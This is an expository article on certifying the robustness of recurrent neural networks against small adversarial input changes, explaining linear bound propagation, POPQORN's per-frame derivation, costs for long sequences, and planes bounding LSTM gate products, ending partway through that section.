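# Certifying the adversarial robustness of recurrent neural networks

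## Adversarial perturbations, certified bounds and recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time, such as a sentence word by word, and carries a summary of what it has read from each step to the next. Like other neural networks, it can give a different answer when someone changes its input too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Attack algorithms search for these inputs, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had withstood earlier ones. Certification computes a distance and proves that no change to the input within it alters the answer.

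Practical methods for computing such proofs appeared around 2017 and 2018 for feed-forward networks, in which data pass once through a stack of layers. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) extended one family of these methods to recurrent networks, producing what they describe as the first robustness evaluation of such networks that comes with a guarantee.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

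A classifier takes an input vector $x$, computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $x_0$ be an input for which it predicts class $c$. The size of a change to $x_0$ is usually measured with an $\ell_p$ norm. The $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$ is the set of all $x$ with $\|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon$. For $p=\infty$, the ball contains every input in which no coordinate differs from that of $x_0$ by more than $\varepsilon$. For $p=2$, the size of a change is its straight-line length. For $p=1$, it is the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker may change a single coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ or divide that total among many.

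The minimum adversarial perturbation is the size of the smallest change to $x_0$ that makes the classifier assign a class other than $c$. A certified lower bound is a radius within which no such change can exist, as established by a proof, so it never exceeds the minimum adversarial perturbation. An attack gives an upper bound, because an adversarial example at distance $r$ shows that the minimum is at most $r$. For a toy classifier of handwritten digits, with 20 neurons per layer and $p=\infty$, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports an average certified radius of 0.031, an exact minimum of 0.078 and attacks that succeed at 0.081.

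A certificate covers only one input. It guarantees that the answer stays $c$ throughout the ball, but $c$ may still be wrong.

Certification methods settle for a lower bound because the exact minimum is hard to compute. The difficulty comes from the activation functions, the nonlinear functions that a network applies to each neuron's value. The most common is the ReLU, $\max(y,0)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every neuron's sign were known, the network would reduce to a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and the nearest adversarial input would be easy to find. But each neuron whose value can take either sign inside the ball splits the problem into two cases, so thirty such neurons allow up to $2^{30}$ combinations, more than a billion. Weng and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues, who built the exact solver Reluplex,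 with the 2017 proof that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact minimum for all ReLU networks unless P = NP.

Weng and colleagues show, by a reduction from the set-cover problem, that even approximating the smallest adversarial perturbation is hard in the $\ell_1$ norm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ of the minimum for every ReLU network with $n$ neurons. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier. They explain why exact solvers have been limited to small networks, and why fast methods don't guarantee how far their certified radius is below the true minimum.

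### How linear bound propagation works

Write a feed-forward network with $L$ layers as

$$y^{(k)}=W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)},\qquad h^{(k)}=\sigma(y^{(k)}),\qquad h^{(0)}=x,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and the scores are the last layer's values, $f(x)=y^{(L)}$. For a rival class $j$, define the margin $m(x)=f_c(x)-f_j(x)$. The answer stays $c$ throughout the ball if the smallest margin there is positive for every rival. Since both scores are affine in $h^{(L-1)}$, the margin is too, with row $c$ minus row $j$ of $W^{(L)}$ as its weights. Bounding this difference directly gives a better result than bounding the two scores separately, because whatever the scores have in common drops out.

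Interval bound propagation is the crudest way to bound $m$. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the inputs of a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ lie in intervals with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, its pre-activation lies within $w^\top\mu+b\pm|w|^\top\rho$. When the activation function $\sigma$ is increasing, applying it to both ends of this interval gives bounds on the neuron's output. The method takes little more computation than running the network twice. However, it ignores the fact that the neurons of a layer all depend on the same input, so it allows combinations of values that no input can produce.

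Linear bound propagation keeps that dependence by using linear functions of the input as bounds instead of constants. Weng and colleagues did this for ReLU networks with Fast-Lin. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised it to other activations with CROWN.

The procedure requires pre-activation bounds for every neuron, meaning a proven range $[l,u]$ for the value $y$ that enters its activation function. In the first layer, $y$ is an affine function of the input, so its range over the ball has an exact formula. For a neuron in a later layer, the algorithm treats that neuron as the output of a shorter network and runs the whole procedure on it, using the ranges already computed for the earlier layers. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the depth, and Zhang and colleagues give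 it as $O(L^2n^3)$ for $L$ layers of $n$ neurons.

With $l$ and $u$ in hand, the algorithm draws one straight line above the activation function and one below it, each valid on $[l,u]$. A ReLU with $l\ge0$ is the line $y$ itself, and one with $u\le0$ is the constant 0, so neither case loses anything. If $l<0<u$, the best upper line is the chord between the two ends,

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l),$$

and any line $\alpha y$ with $0\le\alpha\le1$ lies below. Fast-Lin gives the lower line the slope of the chord. CROWN chooses $\alpha=1$ when $u\ge|l|$ and $\alpha=0$ otherwise. The area between such a line and the ReLU is $\tfrac12(\alpha l^2+(1-\alpha)u^2)$, which is linear in $\alpha$, so one of the two extreme slopes always minimises it.

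Recurrent networks mostly use tanh and the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-y})$, two S-shaped curves that bend upwards for negative $y$ and downwards for positive $y$. When the whole range is positive, the chord lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it; when the whole range is negative, the two swap places. A range that straddles zero takes more care. CROWN's upper line then starts at the left end of the curve, $(l,\sigma(l))$, and touches the curve at a point $d\ge0$ that satisfies

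$$\frac{\sigma(d)-\sigma(l)}{d-l}=\sigma'(d).$$

A binary search finds $d$. If $d$ falls beyond $u$, the upper line is the chord. The mirrored construction, starting from the right end, gives the lower line.

The looseness of the lines depends heavily on the pre-activation range. For tanh, the upper line passes about 0.05 above the curve at $y=0$ when the range is $[-1,1]$, and about 0.32 above it when the range is $[-3,3]$. Loose pre-activation bounds therefore produce loose lines, which produce looser pre-activation bounds in the next layer.

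Now suppose the algorithm wants a lower bound on the margin and has reached the form $m(x)\ge w^\top h^{(k)}+\text{const}$. Each $h_r^{(k)}$ is $\sigma(y_r^{(k)})$. If its weight $w_r$ is positive, a smaller $h_r^{(k)}$ makes the sum smaller, so the algorithm substitutes the lower line. If $w_r$ is negative, it substitutes the upper line. With $s_r$ and $\tau_r$ for the slope and intercept of the chosen line,

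$$m(x)\ \ge\ (w\odot s)^\top y^{(k)}+w^\top\tau+\text{const},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer's own definition turns $y^{(k)}$ into $W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)}$, which gives a new weight row $(w\odot s)^\top W^{(k)}$ on the layer below, and the same step repeats until only the input remains. This is back-substitution. The multiplication by $W^{(k)}$ adds up every path from a neuron in the layer below to the output before anyone looks at the sign, and opposing effects cancel there. An upper bound on $m$ follows from the same steps with the two lines exchanged.

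What remains is a linear function $a^\top x+\beta$ below the margin, and Hölder's inequality gives its extremes over the ball without any optimisation:

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon}(a^\top x+\beta)=a^\top x_0+\beta-\varepsilon\|a\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The maximum has a plus sign before $\varepsilon$. For $p=\infty$, the norm on the right is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, the radius $\varepsilon$ is certified.

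Finding the largest radius that the method can certify takes a binary search, because the slopes and intercepts of the linear bounds all change with $\varepsilon$ and there is no closed formula for the radius. The search tries a radius, recomputes every bound from the first layer up, and then tries a larger radius if certification succeeds or a smaller one if it fails. The method is sound, because every success proves robustness at that radius, but incomplete, because a failure may only mean that the linear bounds were too loose.

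Other groups derived nearly the same computation in different ways. Weng and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter had derived the layer-by-layer bounds of Fast-Lin from the dual of a linear program. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, comes from program analysis. For each neuron, it stores a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound and an interval. It sets the slope of the ReLU's lower bound to 0 or 1, whichever gives the relaxation the smaller area, and it accounts for floating-point rounding errors.

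### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and a margin in which one unit counts for the answer and the other against it:

$$y_1=x_1+x_2+1,\qquad y_2=x_1+1,\qquad m(x)=\max(y_1,0)-\max(y_2,0)+1.2.$$

At $x_0=(0,0)$ the margin is 1.2. Let each input move by up to 1, so $p=\infty$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Then $y_1$ lies in $[-1,3]$ and $y_2$ in $[0,2]$. Both units increase with $x_1$, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of $x_1$.

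Interval bounds do not capture this because they combine the first unit's minimum, 0, with the second unit's maximum, 2, which gives a lower bound of $0-2+1.2=-0.8$. No input produces both values, since the second unit reaches 2 only at $x_1=1$, where the first is at least 1.

For the linear lower bound, the second unit never goes negative and passes through exactly. The first can take either sign and has a positive weight, so it needs its lower line. CROWN compares $u=3$ with $|l|=1$ and takes slope 1, which gives

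$$m(x)\ \ge\ (x_1+x_2+1)-(x_1+1)+1.2\ =\ x_2+1.2.$$

The input $x_1$ cancels out, and the minimum over the ball is 0.2, which is also the true minimum. Fast-Lin's slope of 3/4 instead gives $-0.25x_1+0.75x_2+0.95$, whose minimum is $-0.05$, so it narrowly fails to give a certificate. Both methods use the same upper line, which gives the upper bound $-0.25x_1+0.75x_2+1.7$. The maximum of this bound over the ball is 2.7, compared with a true maximum of 2.2.

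Repeating the calculation for other radii gives the last column of the table.

| Method | Range of the margin at $\varepsilon=1$ | Largest radius with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.8 to 4.2 | 0.40 |
| Linear bounds, Fast-Lin's lines | −0.05 to 2.7 | 0.96 |
| Linear bounds, CROWN's lines | 0.2 to 2.7 | 1.10 |
| True values | 0.2 to 2.2 | 1.20 (minimum adversarial perturbation) |

An attack that happened on $x=(0.5,-1.5)$, where the margin is $-0.3$, would add an upper bound of 1.5.

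This network suits CROWN's choice of slope, but others do not. For the function $\max(2x+1,0)-\max(x+1,0)$ with a single input $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the true minimum is $-0.5$. Fast-Lin gives a lower bound of $-0.75$ and CROWN gives $-1$, while a slope of 1/2, which neither method would pick, gives exactly $-0.5$. Minimising the area of one neuron's relaxation therefore does not always give the best bound on the output, and later verifiers such as α-CROWN optimise the slope instead.

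In deeper networks, usually none of these methods finds the true output range. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example of a network with two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. Interval arithmetic bounds its output between −56 and 32, and CROWN bounds it between −42 and 24.3. The true range is −33 to about 18.9, so CROWN removes a little over half of the excess width in the interval bounds.

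### Convolutions, pooling and residual connections

Image classifiers rely on convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A convolution is thus an affine map with many repeated and many zero weights, and linear bound propagation handles it exactly, without drawing any lines. One can write it out as a large sparse matrix and run Fast-Lin or CROWN as before. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, avoid the matrix. Substituting one convolution into another yields a convolution again, so their method keeps the bounds in that form all the way back to the input, with speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin in their tests. Batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each value with fixed constants once training is over, is affine too. A residual block adds its own input to its output, and in the linear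 bound this adds an identity to the coefficients. Only max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values $y_i\in[l_i,u_i]$, needs a new enclosure. When the ranges overlap, the upper bound in CNN-Cert has the form

$$\max_i y_i\ \le\ \gamma+\sum_i\frac{u_i-\gamma}{u_i-l_i}\,(y_i-l_i),$$

with $\gamma$ between the largest $l_i$ and the smallest $u_i$. To see why it holds, take the largest of the values. Its own term plus $\gamma$ equals $u_i$ at the top of its range and $\gamma\ge l_i$ at the bottom, and no other term is negative. The right-hand side is a linear function of several variables at once, where the activation functions needed only lines in one variable.

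### The three recurrent cells

A recurrent network applies one block of computation, the cell, again and again with the same weights. Each application is a time step, and the part of the input that the cell reads at that step is a frame: a word, say, or a strip of an image. In a vanilla RNN, the simplest kind, the cell mixes the frame $x^{(t)}$ with the hidden state $a^{(t-1)}$ from the previous time step. In the notation of Ko and colleagues, with $t$ for the time step,

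$$a^{(t)}=\sigma\!\left(W^{aa}a^{(t-1)}+W^{ax}x^{(t)}+b^a\right),\qquad F=W^{Fa}a^{(T)}+b^F,$$

where $\sigma$ is usually tanh or ReLU and the class scores $F$ come from the hidden state after the last time step $T$. Ko and colleagues call time steps "layers", so their "2-layer RNN" is one cell applied twice. A stacked layer is a different thing, a second recurrent layer that reads the hidden states of the first. Writing out all $T$ time steps in a row, which is called unrolling, turns the network into a feed-forward one with repeated weights and a new piece of input at every level.

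The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second state, the cell state $c^{(t)}$, and gates that control what enters and leaves it. From here on, $\sigma$ means the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

$$\begin{aligned}
i^{(t)}&=\sigma(W^{ix}x^{(t)}+W^{ia}a^{(t-1)}+b^i)\\
f^{(t)}&=\sigma(W^{fx}x^{(t)}+W^{fa}a^{(t-1)}+b^f)\\
g^{(t)}&=\tanh(W^{gx}x^{(t)}+W^{ga}a^{(t-1)}+b^g)\\
o^{(t)}&=\sigma(W^{ox}x^{(t)}+W^{oa}a^{(t-1)}+b^o)\\
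c^{(t)}&=f^{(t)}\odot c^{(t-1)}+i^{(t)}\odot g^{(t)}\\
a^{(t)}&=o^{(t)}\odot\tanh(c^{(t)})
\end{aligned}$$

The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The cell gate $g$ computes new content, the input gate $i$ sets how much of that content is added, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, makes do with one state. In a common form its equations are

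$$\begin{aligned}
r^{(t)}&=\sigma(W^{rx}x^{(t)}+W^{ra}a^{(t-1)}+b^r)\\
z^{(t)}&=\sigma(W^{zx}x^{(t)}+W^{za}a^{(t-1)}+b^z)\\
n^{(t)}&=\tanh\!\left(W^{nx}x^{(t)}+b^{nx}+r^{(t)}\odot(W^{na}a^{(t-1)}+b^{na})\right)\\
a^{(t)}&=(1-z^{(t)})\odot n^{(t)}+z^{(t)}\odot a^{(t-1)}
\end{aligned}$$

The reset gate $r$ sets how much the old state contributes to the proposed new state $n$, and the update gate $z$ sets the proportions in which the cell mixes the old state with $n$. Some versions apply the reset gate to $a^{(t-1)}$ before the matrix multiplication instead of after.

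A vanilla RNN consists of affine maps and activation functions of one variable, so its only nonlinearities can be bounded by lines above and below tanh or ReLU. Gated cells also multiply one varying quantity by another. An LSTM computes three such products for each hidden unit at each time step: $f\odot c$, which has the form $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, and $i\odot g$ and $o\odot\tanh(c)$, which have the form $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$. A GRU has them in the reset term and in both terms of the final mixture. Because each product depends on two variables, bounding it requires a pair of planes, which are linear functions of both variables. One lies above the product and the other below it over the whole rectangle of values the variables can take.

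The size of that rectangle depends on the type of cell. A GRU that starts from a zero state keeps every entry of its hidden state between −1 and 1, because each new state is a weighted average of the old one and a tanh. An LSTM's cell state can grow by almost 1 at every time step, so after 14 steps from zero, the equations alone only limit each entry to between −14 and 14.

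## Bounding a vanilla recurrent network whose input arrives at every time step

Fast-Lin, CROWN and related methods for feed-forward networks assume that the whole input enters at the first layer, but a recurrent network, even one without gates, reads a new frame at every time step. Ko and colleagues give this as one reason the earlier methods do not directly apply.

Unrolling a vanilla RNN over $T$ time steps gives a feed-forward network with $T$ hidden layers that share the same weights. Sharing weights doesn't change the calculation, since back-substitution multiplies by whatever matrix a layer has. It doesn't save any work either, because the pre-activation ranges differ from step to step, and so do the lines that bound the activation function.

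One could rebuild the network so that the first layer receives all $T$ frames and each layer copies the frames not yet read to the layer above. Copying is affine, so linear bounds pass through it without loss, and a feed-forward verifier could process the result. But the copies make the layers much wider, and a verifier written for a single $\ell_p$ ball would limit the change to the whole sequence instead of the change to each frame. Ko and colleagues instead adapt the derivation, which requires only small changes. They restrict the derivation to classifiers because it is less clear what counts as a mistake in other tasks.

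### The bound for two time steps

Let the network read two frames, $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$, and let each frame lie within $\varepsilon$ of its original value $x_0^{(t)}$ in the $\ell_p$ norm. The initial state $a^{(0)}$ is fixed. Write the pre-activation at step $t$ as

$$y^{(t)}=W^{aa}a^{(t-1)}+W^{ax}x^{(t)}+b^a,$$

and suppose for now that a range for each of its entries is already known. The aim is an upper bound on the score $F_j$ of class $j$.

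The score is $F_j=v^{(2)}\sigma(y^{(2)})+b^F_j$, where the row vector $v^{(2)}$ is row $j$ of $W^{Fa}$. As in a feed-forward network, the algorithm replaces each $\sigma(y_r^{(2)})$ by its upper line where $v_r^{(2)}$ is positive and by its lower line where $v_r^{(2)}$ is negative. Let $s^{(2)}$ hold the slopes of the chosen lines and $\tau^{(2)}$ their intercepts, and let $\Lambda^{(2)}=v^{(2)}\odot s^{(2)}$. Then

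$$F_j\ \le\ \Lambda^{(2)}y^{(2)}+v^{(2)}\tau^{(2)}+b^F_j.$$

Inserting the definition of $y^{(2)}$ gives

$$F_j\ \le\ \Lambda^{(2)}W^{aa}a^{(1)}+\Lambda^{(2)}W^{ax}x^{(2)}+\Lambda^{(2)}b^a+v^{(2)}\tau^{(2)}+b^F_j.$$

A feed-forward network would have no term in $x^{(2)}$ here. That term needs no further work, because it is already a linear function of an input, and the algorithm sets it aside. The hidden state $a^{(1)}$ is still a nonlinear function of the first frame. Its coefficients $v^{(1)}=\Lambda^{(2)}W^{aa}$ now play the part that row $j$ of $W^{Fa}$ played before. Their signs decide which lines to use at step 1, and with $\Lambda^{(1)}=v^{(1)}\odot s^{(1)}$ the same substitution produces

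$$F_j\ \le\ \Lambda^{(1)}W^{aa}a^{(0)}+\Lambda^{(1)}W^{ax}x^{(1)}+\Lambda^{(2)}W^{ax}x^{(2)}+\sum_{t=1}^{2}\left(\Lambda^{(t)}b^a+v^{(t)}\tau^{(t)}\right)+b^F_j.$$

The right-hand side is linear in both frames. Since the attacker can change one frame without using up any of the allowance for the other, the maximum of the sum is the sum of the two maxima. Hölder's inequality gives each of them, so the most that the perturbation can add is

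$$\varepsilon\,\|\Lambda^{(1)}W^{ax}\|_q+\varepsilon\,\|\Lambda^{(2)}W^{ax}\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

### Any number of time steps

For $T$ steps the algorithm starts from $v^{(T)}=W^{Fa}_{j,:}$ and works backwards with

$$\Lambda^{(t)}=v^{(t)}\odot s^{(t)},\qquad v^{(t-1)}=\Lambda^{(t)}W^{aa}.$$

Each step leaves behind one row of coefficients, $w^{(t)}=\Lambda^{(t)}W^{ax}$, for the frame read at that step. The upper bound on the score over all permitted inputs is

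$$\gamma_j^U=v^{(0)}a^{(0)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w^{(t)}x_0^{(t)}+\varepsilon\,\|w^{(t)}\|_q+\Lambda^{(t)}b^a+v^{(t)}\tau^{(t)}\right)+b^F_j.$$

For the lower bound $\gamma_j^L$, the two lines swap places and $\varepsilon$ gets a minus sign. If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class, no permitted change to the input alters the prediction. As before, a binary search looks for the largest $\varepsilon$ that passes this test.

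The lines, the rule that picks between them by sign, the back-substitution, Hölder's inequality and the search all come unchanged from feed-forward certification. The method is still sound but incomplete. Ko and colleagues added the rows $w^{(t)}$, with a separate dual norm for each frame.

POPQORN's final comparison could also be tighter. It bounds the scores of two classes separately, but the recursion could bound the margin between them by starting from the difference between two rows of $W^{Fa}$. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, do bound this margin with Prover, a verifier that builds on DeepPoly.

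### Why long sequences cost more and lose more

The derivation assumed that the pre-activation ranges were known. The algorithm computes them as in a feed-forward network, by a separate back-substitution from each time step to the first frame. Back-substitution takes one backward step from time step 2, two from time step 3, and so on.

This makes $T(T+1)/2$ backward steps, including those in the last run from the scores down to the input, or 10 steps for a sequence of 4 frames and 105 for one of 14. With $s$ hidden units, most of these steps multiply two $s\times s$ matrices, so the work grows roughly as $T^2s^3$ for each radius that the binary search tries. Ko and colleagues report that 1,000 inputs on a server with 16 GPUs took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for LSTMs with 14. The time therefore grew about sixfold, while the number of backward steps grew about tenfold.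 Part of the difference is probably because LSTMs also need bounding planes for their gate products, whose number grows only linearly with sequence length.

Passing intervals forward takes much less computation. The recurrent-network code in GAMSPy, a Python library for building optimisation models, uses this method. It starts from a zero state unless the user supplies another, then combines the interval for the hidden state with the interval for the new frame at each time step. The computation grows in proportion to $T$, but the intervals can become very wide.

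A network with one input number per step and two hidden ReLU units, $p$ and $q$, shows how wide:

$$p^{(t)}=\max\!\left(p^{(t-1)}-q^{(t-1)}+x^{(t)},\,0\right),\qquad q^{(t)}=\max\!\left(x^{(t)}+1,\,0\right).$$

Both units start at zero. Let every original input be 0 and let $\varepsilon=1$. Then $x^{(t)}+1$ is never negative, so $q^{(t)}=x^{(t)}+1$ exactly and only $p$ needs a relaxation. The unit $p$ never exceeds $q$, so the pre-activation of $p$ is at most $x^{(t)}$ and therefore at most 1, however long the sequence is. The table compares this true maximum with the upper bound from each method.

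| Largest pre-activation of $p$ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Back-substitution with CROWN's lines | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.99 |
| Intervals passed forward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Interval arithmetic adds 1 at every step, without end, because it combines a large $p$ with a small $q$, which no input produces. At step 3, back-substitution gives

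$$y_p^{(3)}\ \le\ x^{(3)}-\tfrac23x^{(2)}-\tfrac16x^{(1)}-\tfrac12,$$

with one coefficient for each frame, and the maximum of this expression is $1+\tfrac23+\tfrac16-\tfrac12=1.33$.

The excess of 0.33 comes from the lines drawn at steps 1 and 2, and it makes the next line looser. At step 3, a chord drawn for the true range of $p$'s pre-activation, $[-3,1]$, would pass 0.75 above the ReLU at zero, while the chord for the proven range, $[-3,1.33]$, passes 0.92 above it. The looser chord widens the proven range at step 4, and so on. In this network the proven maximum eventually levels off at 3.

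How far slack spreads in a trained network depends on its weights. Each backward step multiplies the coefficients by the slopes and by $W^{aa}$, and errors from early steps fade if this shrinks the coefficients and grow if it enlarges them. With tanh, every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, so the row sums of $|W^{aa}|$ limit how much the hidden state can contribute to a pre-activation. ReLU has no such limit, and even with tanh, a range near the limit may still be so wide that the lines approximate the curve poorly.

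Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, offer some evidence that the bounds are loose on trained networks. They raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 in steps of 0.001, up to 0.1, until POPQORN's bounds first failed to certify an input. At that radius, they selected hidden units whose range included zero, split each range into a negative and a positive part, and tried to certify the two parts separately. After a split, the bounds on a ReLU are exact on each part, and a tanh can be bounded by tighter lines. They split units at earlier time steps first, because tightening a range there also tightens the ranges that follow.

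When splitting succeeds, the input was robust at that radius and the earlier proof failed only because the bounds were loose. For tanh networks with 64 hidden units that read CIFAR10 images as sequences, splitting certified 30 of 50 previously uncertified inputs at 8 time steps, 15 at 12 steps, 11 at 24 and 4 at 32. On sequences of pen strokes, the numbers also mostly fell with length, though less regularly. With 32 tanh units, splitting certified 19 of 50 such inputs at 30 steps, 11 at 35, 2 at 40 and 9 at 45.

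Lin and Hong conclude that a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error when the sequence is longer. That explanation fits the mechanism, but their counts do not separate it from other possible explanations. They trained a separate network for each sequence length, inputs that stayed uncertified may not have been robust, and many rescues may have extended the certified radius by only 0.001. They also used the first 50 inputs of each dataset, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

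### Which frames may change, and by how much

So far every frame could change by up to $\varepsilon$. Ko and colleagues compare this to camera noise, which affects all parts of a recording. In text, an attacker is more likely to change only one or two words. The derivation also covers this case, because it does not require the same radius for every frame. If frame $t$ has radius $\varepsilon_t$, the perturbation adds $\sum_t\varepsilon_t\|w^{(t)}\|_q$, with $\varepsilon_t=0$ for any frame that cannot change.

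| What the attacker may change | What the perturbation adds to the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Every frame, each by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\sum_t\lVert w^{(t)}\rVert_q$ |
| Frame $k$ only | $\varepsilon\,\lVert w^{(k)}\rVert_q$ |
| The frames in a set $S$ fixed in advance | $\varepsilon\sum_{t\in S}\lVert w^{(t)}\rVert_q$ |
| The whole sequence, by up to $R$ in total | $R\,\lVert(w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(T)})\rVert_q$ |

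The rows $w^{(t)}$ also depend on the threat model, since fewer or smaller changes mean narrower ranges and tighter lines. If only frame $k$ can change, every hidden state before step $k$ has one known value, so the algorithm needs no relaxation there and loses precision only from step $k$ onwards.

An attacker who may pick any three frames is harder to deal with than one confined to a known set of three. A 14-frame sequence has 364 sets of three, and a verifier could check them one by one. It could also compute the ranges as if every frame could change, then add only the three largest values of $\varepsilon\|w^{(t)}\|_q$. This is sound because the lines remain valid for any smaller change, but the bound is looser than if the verifier treated each set separately.

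Certifying each frame separately does not guarantee robustness when several frames change at once. For example, suppose the margin is $1-x^{(1)}-x^{(2)}$ and both inputs start at 0. Either input alone can rise to just below 1 without changing the prediction, but raising both by 0.5 brings the margin to zero.

A radius per frame also has to be converted before anyone can compare it with a radius for a whole image. If all $T$ frames move by $\varepsilon$, the sequence as a whole moves by

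$$\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon^p\right)^{1/p}=T^{1/p}\,\varepsilon.$$

For 14 frames this is $14\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_1$ norm and about $3.7\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is $\varepsilon$, so the per-frame and whole-sequence measures agree. Ko and colleagues give $T^{1/p}\varepsilon$ as the overall distortion their certificate allows, but the certificate covers a change of that size only if the attacker spreads it evenly across the frames. A change of $1.1\varepsilon$ to only one frame is much smaller in total but still lies outside the guarantee. For changes of arbitrary shape, a per-frame certificate guarantees only the radius $\varepsilon$ for the whole sequence. Bounding the whole-sequence ball directly, as in the last row of the table, can certify a larger radius, since the norm of all the coefficients together is never larger than the sum of the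 per-frame norms.

None of these threat models allows the attacker to insert or delete a frame. The proof applies to a network unrolled for a fixed number of steps, and a sequence of a different length requires a different unrolled network.

### Robustness of single frames: pen strokes and questions

Ko and colleagues used the single-frame version to examine which parts of a sequence a classifier depends on most. They computed the certified radius for each frame in turn, holding all the others fixed. Both of their studies used LSTMs, so the bounds also involve planes for the gate products.

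The first study classified handwritten digits from the MNIST sequence dataset, which stores each digit as pen movements. Each frame records how far the pen moved from the previous point. Ko and colleagues drew the certified $\ell_2$ radii as heat maps over the digits and called the frames with the smallest radii "sensitive strokes". In an example of the digit 1, later points generally had larger radii than earlier ones, although the starting point's radius was also fairly large. In an example of a 4, two points had notably small radii, one near the end of the first stroke and the other near the start of the second.

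Their explanation for the trend in the 1 is that the position of a point affects only the points after it, so a late change alters the overall shape less. That is plausible, but the method itself would tend to produce the same pattern, because a change to an early frame passes through more relaxed time steps than a change to a late one, and each relaxation can lower the certified radius. Ryou and colleagues compared POPQORN with two versions of Prover on MNIST images, frame by frame, and all three certified smaller radii for the early frames. Those frames are pieces of an image, so an explanation based on pen strokes does not apply to them.

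The large radius at the starting point of the 1 is better evidence. Slack in the bound can only make a certified radius smaller, so a large one proves that the network tolerates a change of that size, despite all the time steps that follow. When the radius is small, the true minimum for that frame may also be small, or the bound may just be loose, and we can't tell which from the certified radius alone.

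Proving that a network is more sensitive to one frame than to another requires an attack on the first frame and a certificate for the second, because two certified radii alone do not establish the order. If an attack changes the answer by moving frame A by 0.3, and the certified radius for frame B is 0.5, then A has the smaller minimum adversarial perturbation.

In the second study, an LSTM sorted questions from a University of Illinois dataset by the kind of answer they call for. Each frame is a word, represented by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the certified radius is a distance between embeddings. Ko and colleagues underlined the three words with the smallest radii in each question. These included "name" in a question whose answer is an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. They consider this consistent with human judgement and suggest that the radii could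 help distinguish important words from unimportant ones.

The main text presents two questions and two digits, which illustrate the idea but are too few to measure how often the smallest radii pick out the words a person would choose. A method that underlines three words of a short question will sometimes include the obvious one by chance. Distance between embeddings also does not correspond to a number of typing errors or synonyms. The certified ball around a word may contain no other word, and then the certificate does not rule out that replacing the word with its nearest synonym changes the answer.

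## Bounding the products of gates and states in LSTMs and GRUs

For LSTMs and GRUs, Ko and colleagues keep the backward recursion but enclose each gate product between two planes instead of two lines.

Lines in one variable give valid but poor bounds on the product $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, where $x$ is a gate's pre-activation and $y$ is a state between −1 and 1. An upper bound that depends only on $x$ has to hold when $y=1$, so it can't be lower than $\sigma(x)$, although the product is negative for half the values of $y$. Such a bound also has no coefficient for $y$, so back-substitution can't trace the product's dependence on $y$ to the earlier frames that determined it. Any cancellation between those frames and the rest of the network is then lost.

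### The shape of a gate product

For a fixed $x$, the product $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ is a straight line in $y$. For a fixed $y$, it is a stretched or flipped sigmoid in $x$. Its second derivatives form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sigma''(x)\,y&\sigma'(x)\\ \sigma'(x)&0\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $-\sigma'(x)^2$. This is negative for every $x$ and $y$, so the surface is a saddle at every point: it bends upwards in one direction and downwards in another. A plane tangent to a saddle cuts through it. The tangent lines that work so well for tanh therefore have no counterpart here, and a bounding plane can only touch the surface at the edges of the rectangle.

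For a fixed $x$, the plane and the product are both linear in $y$, so a plane that bounds the product along the two edges where $y$ is smallest and largest also bounds it everywhere in between.

The other product, $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$, doesn't have this property. With $s=\sigma(x)$ and $t=\tanh(y)$, the determinant of its second derivatives has the same sign as $t^2(3s-1)-(1-s)$. Near $y=0$ this is negative and the surface is again a saddle. With the gate at $s=0.8$, however, the surface is a dome for $y$ above about 0.40 and a bowl for $y$ below about −0.40. One rectangle can contain all three shapes, so the best plane may touch the surface in the interior or on an edge.

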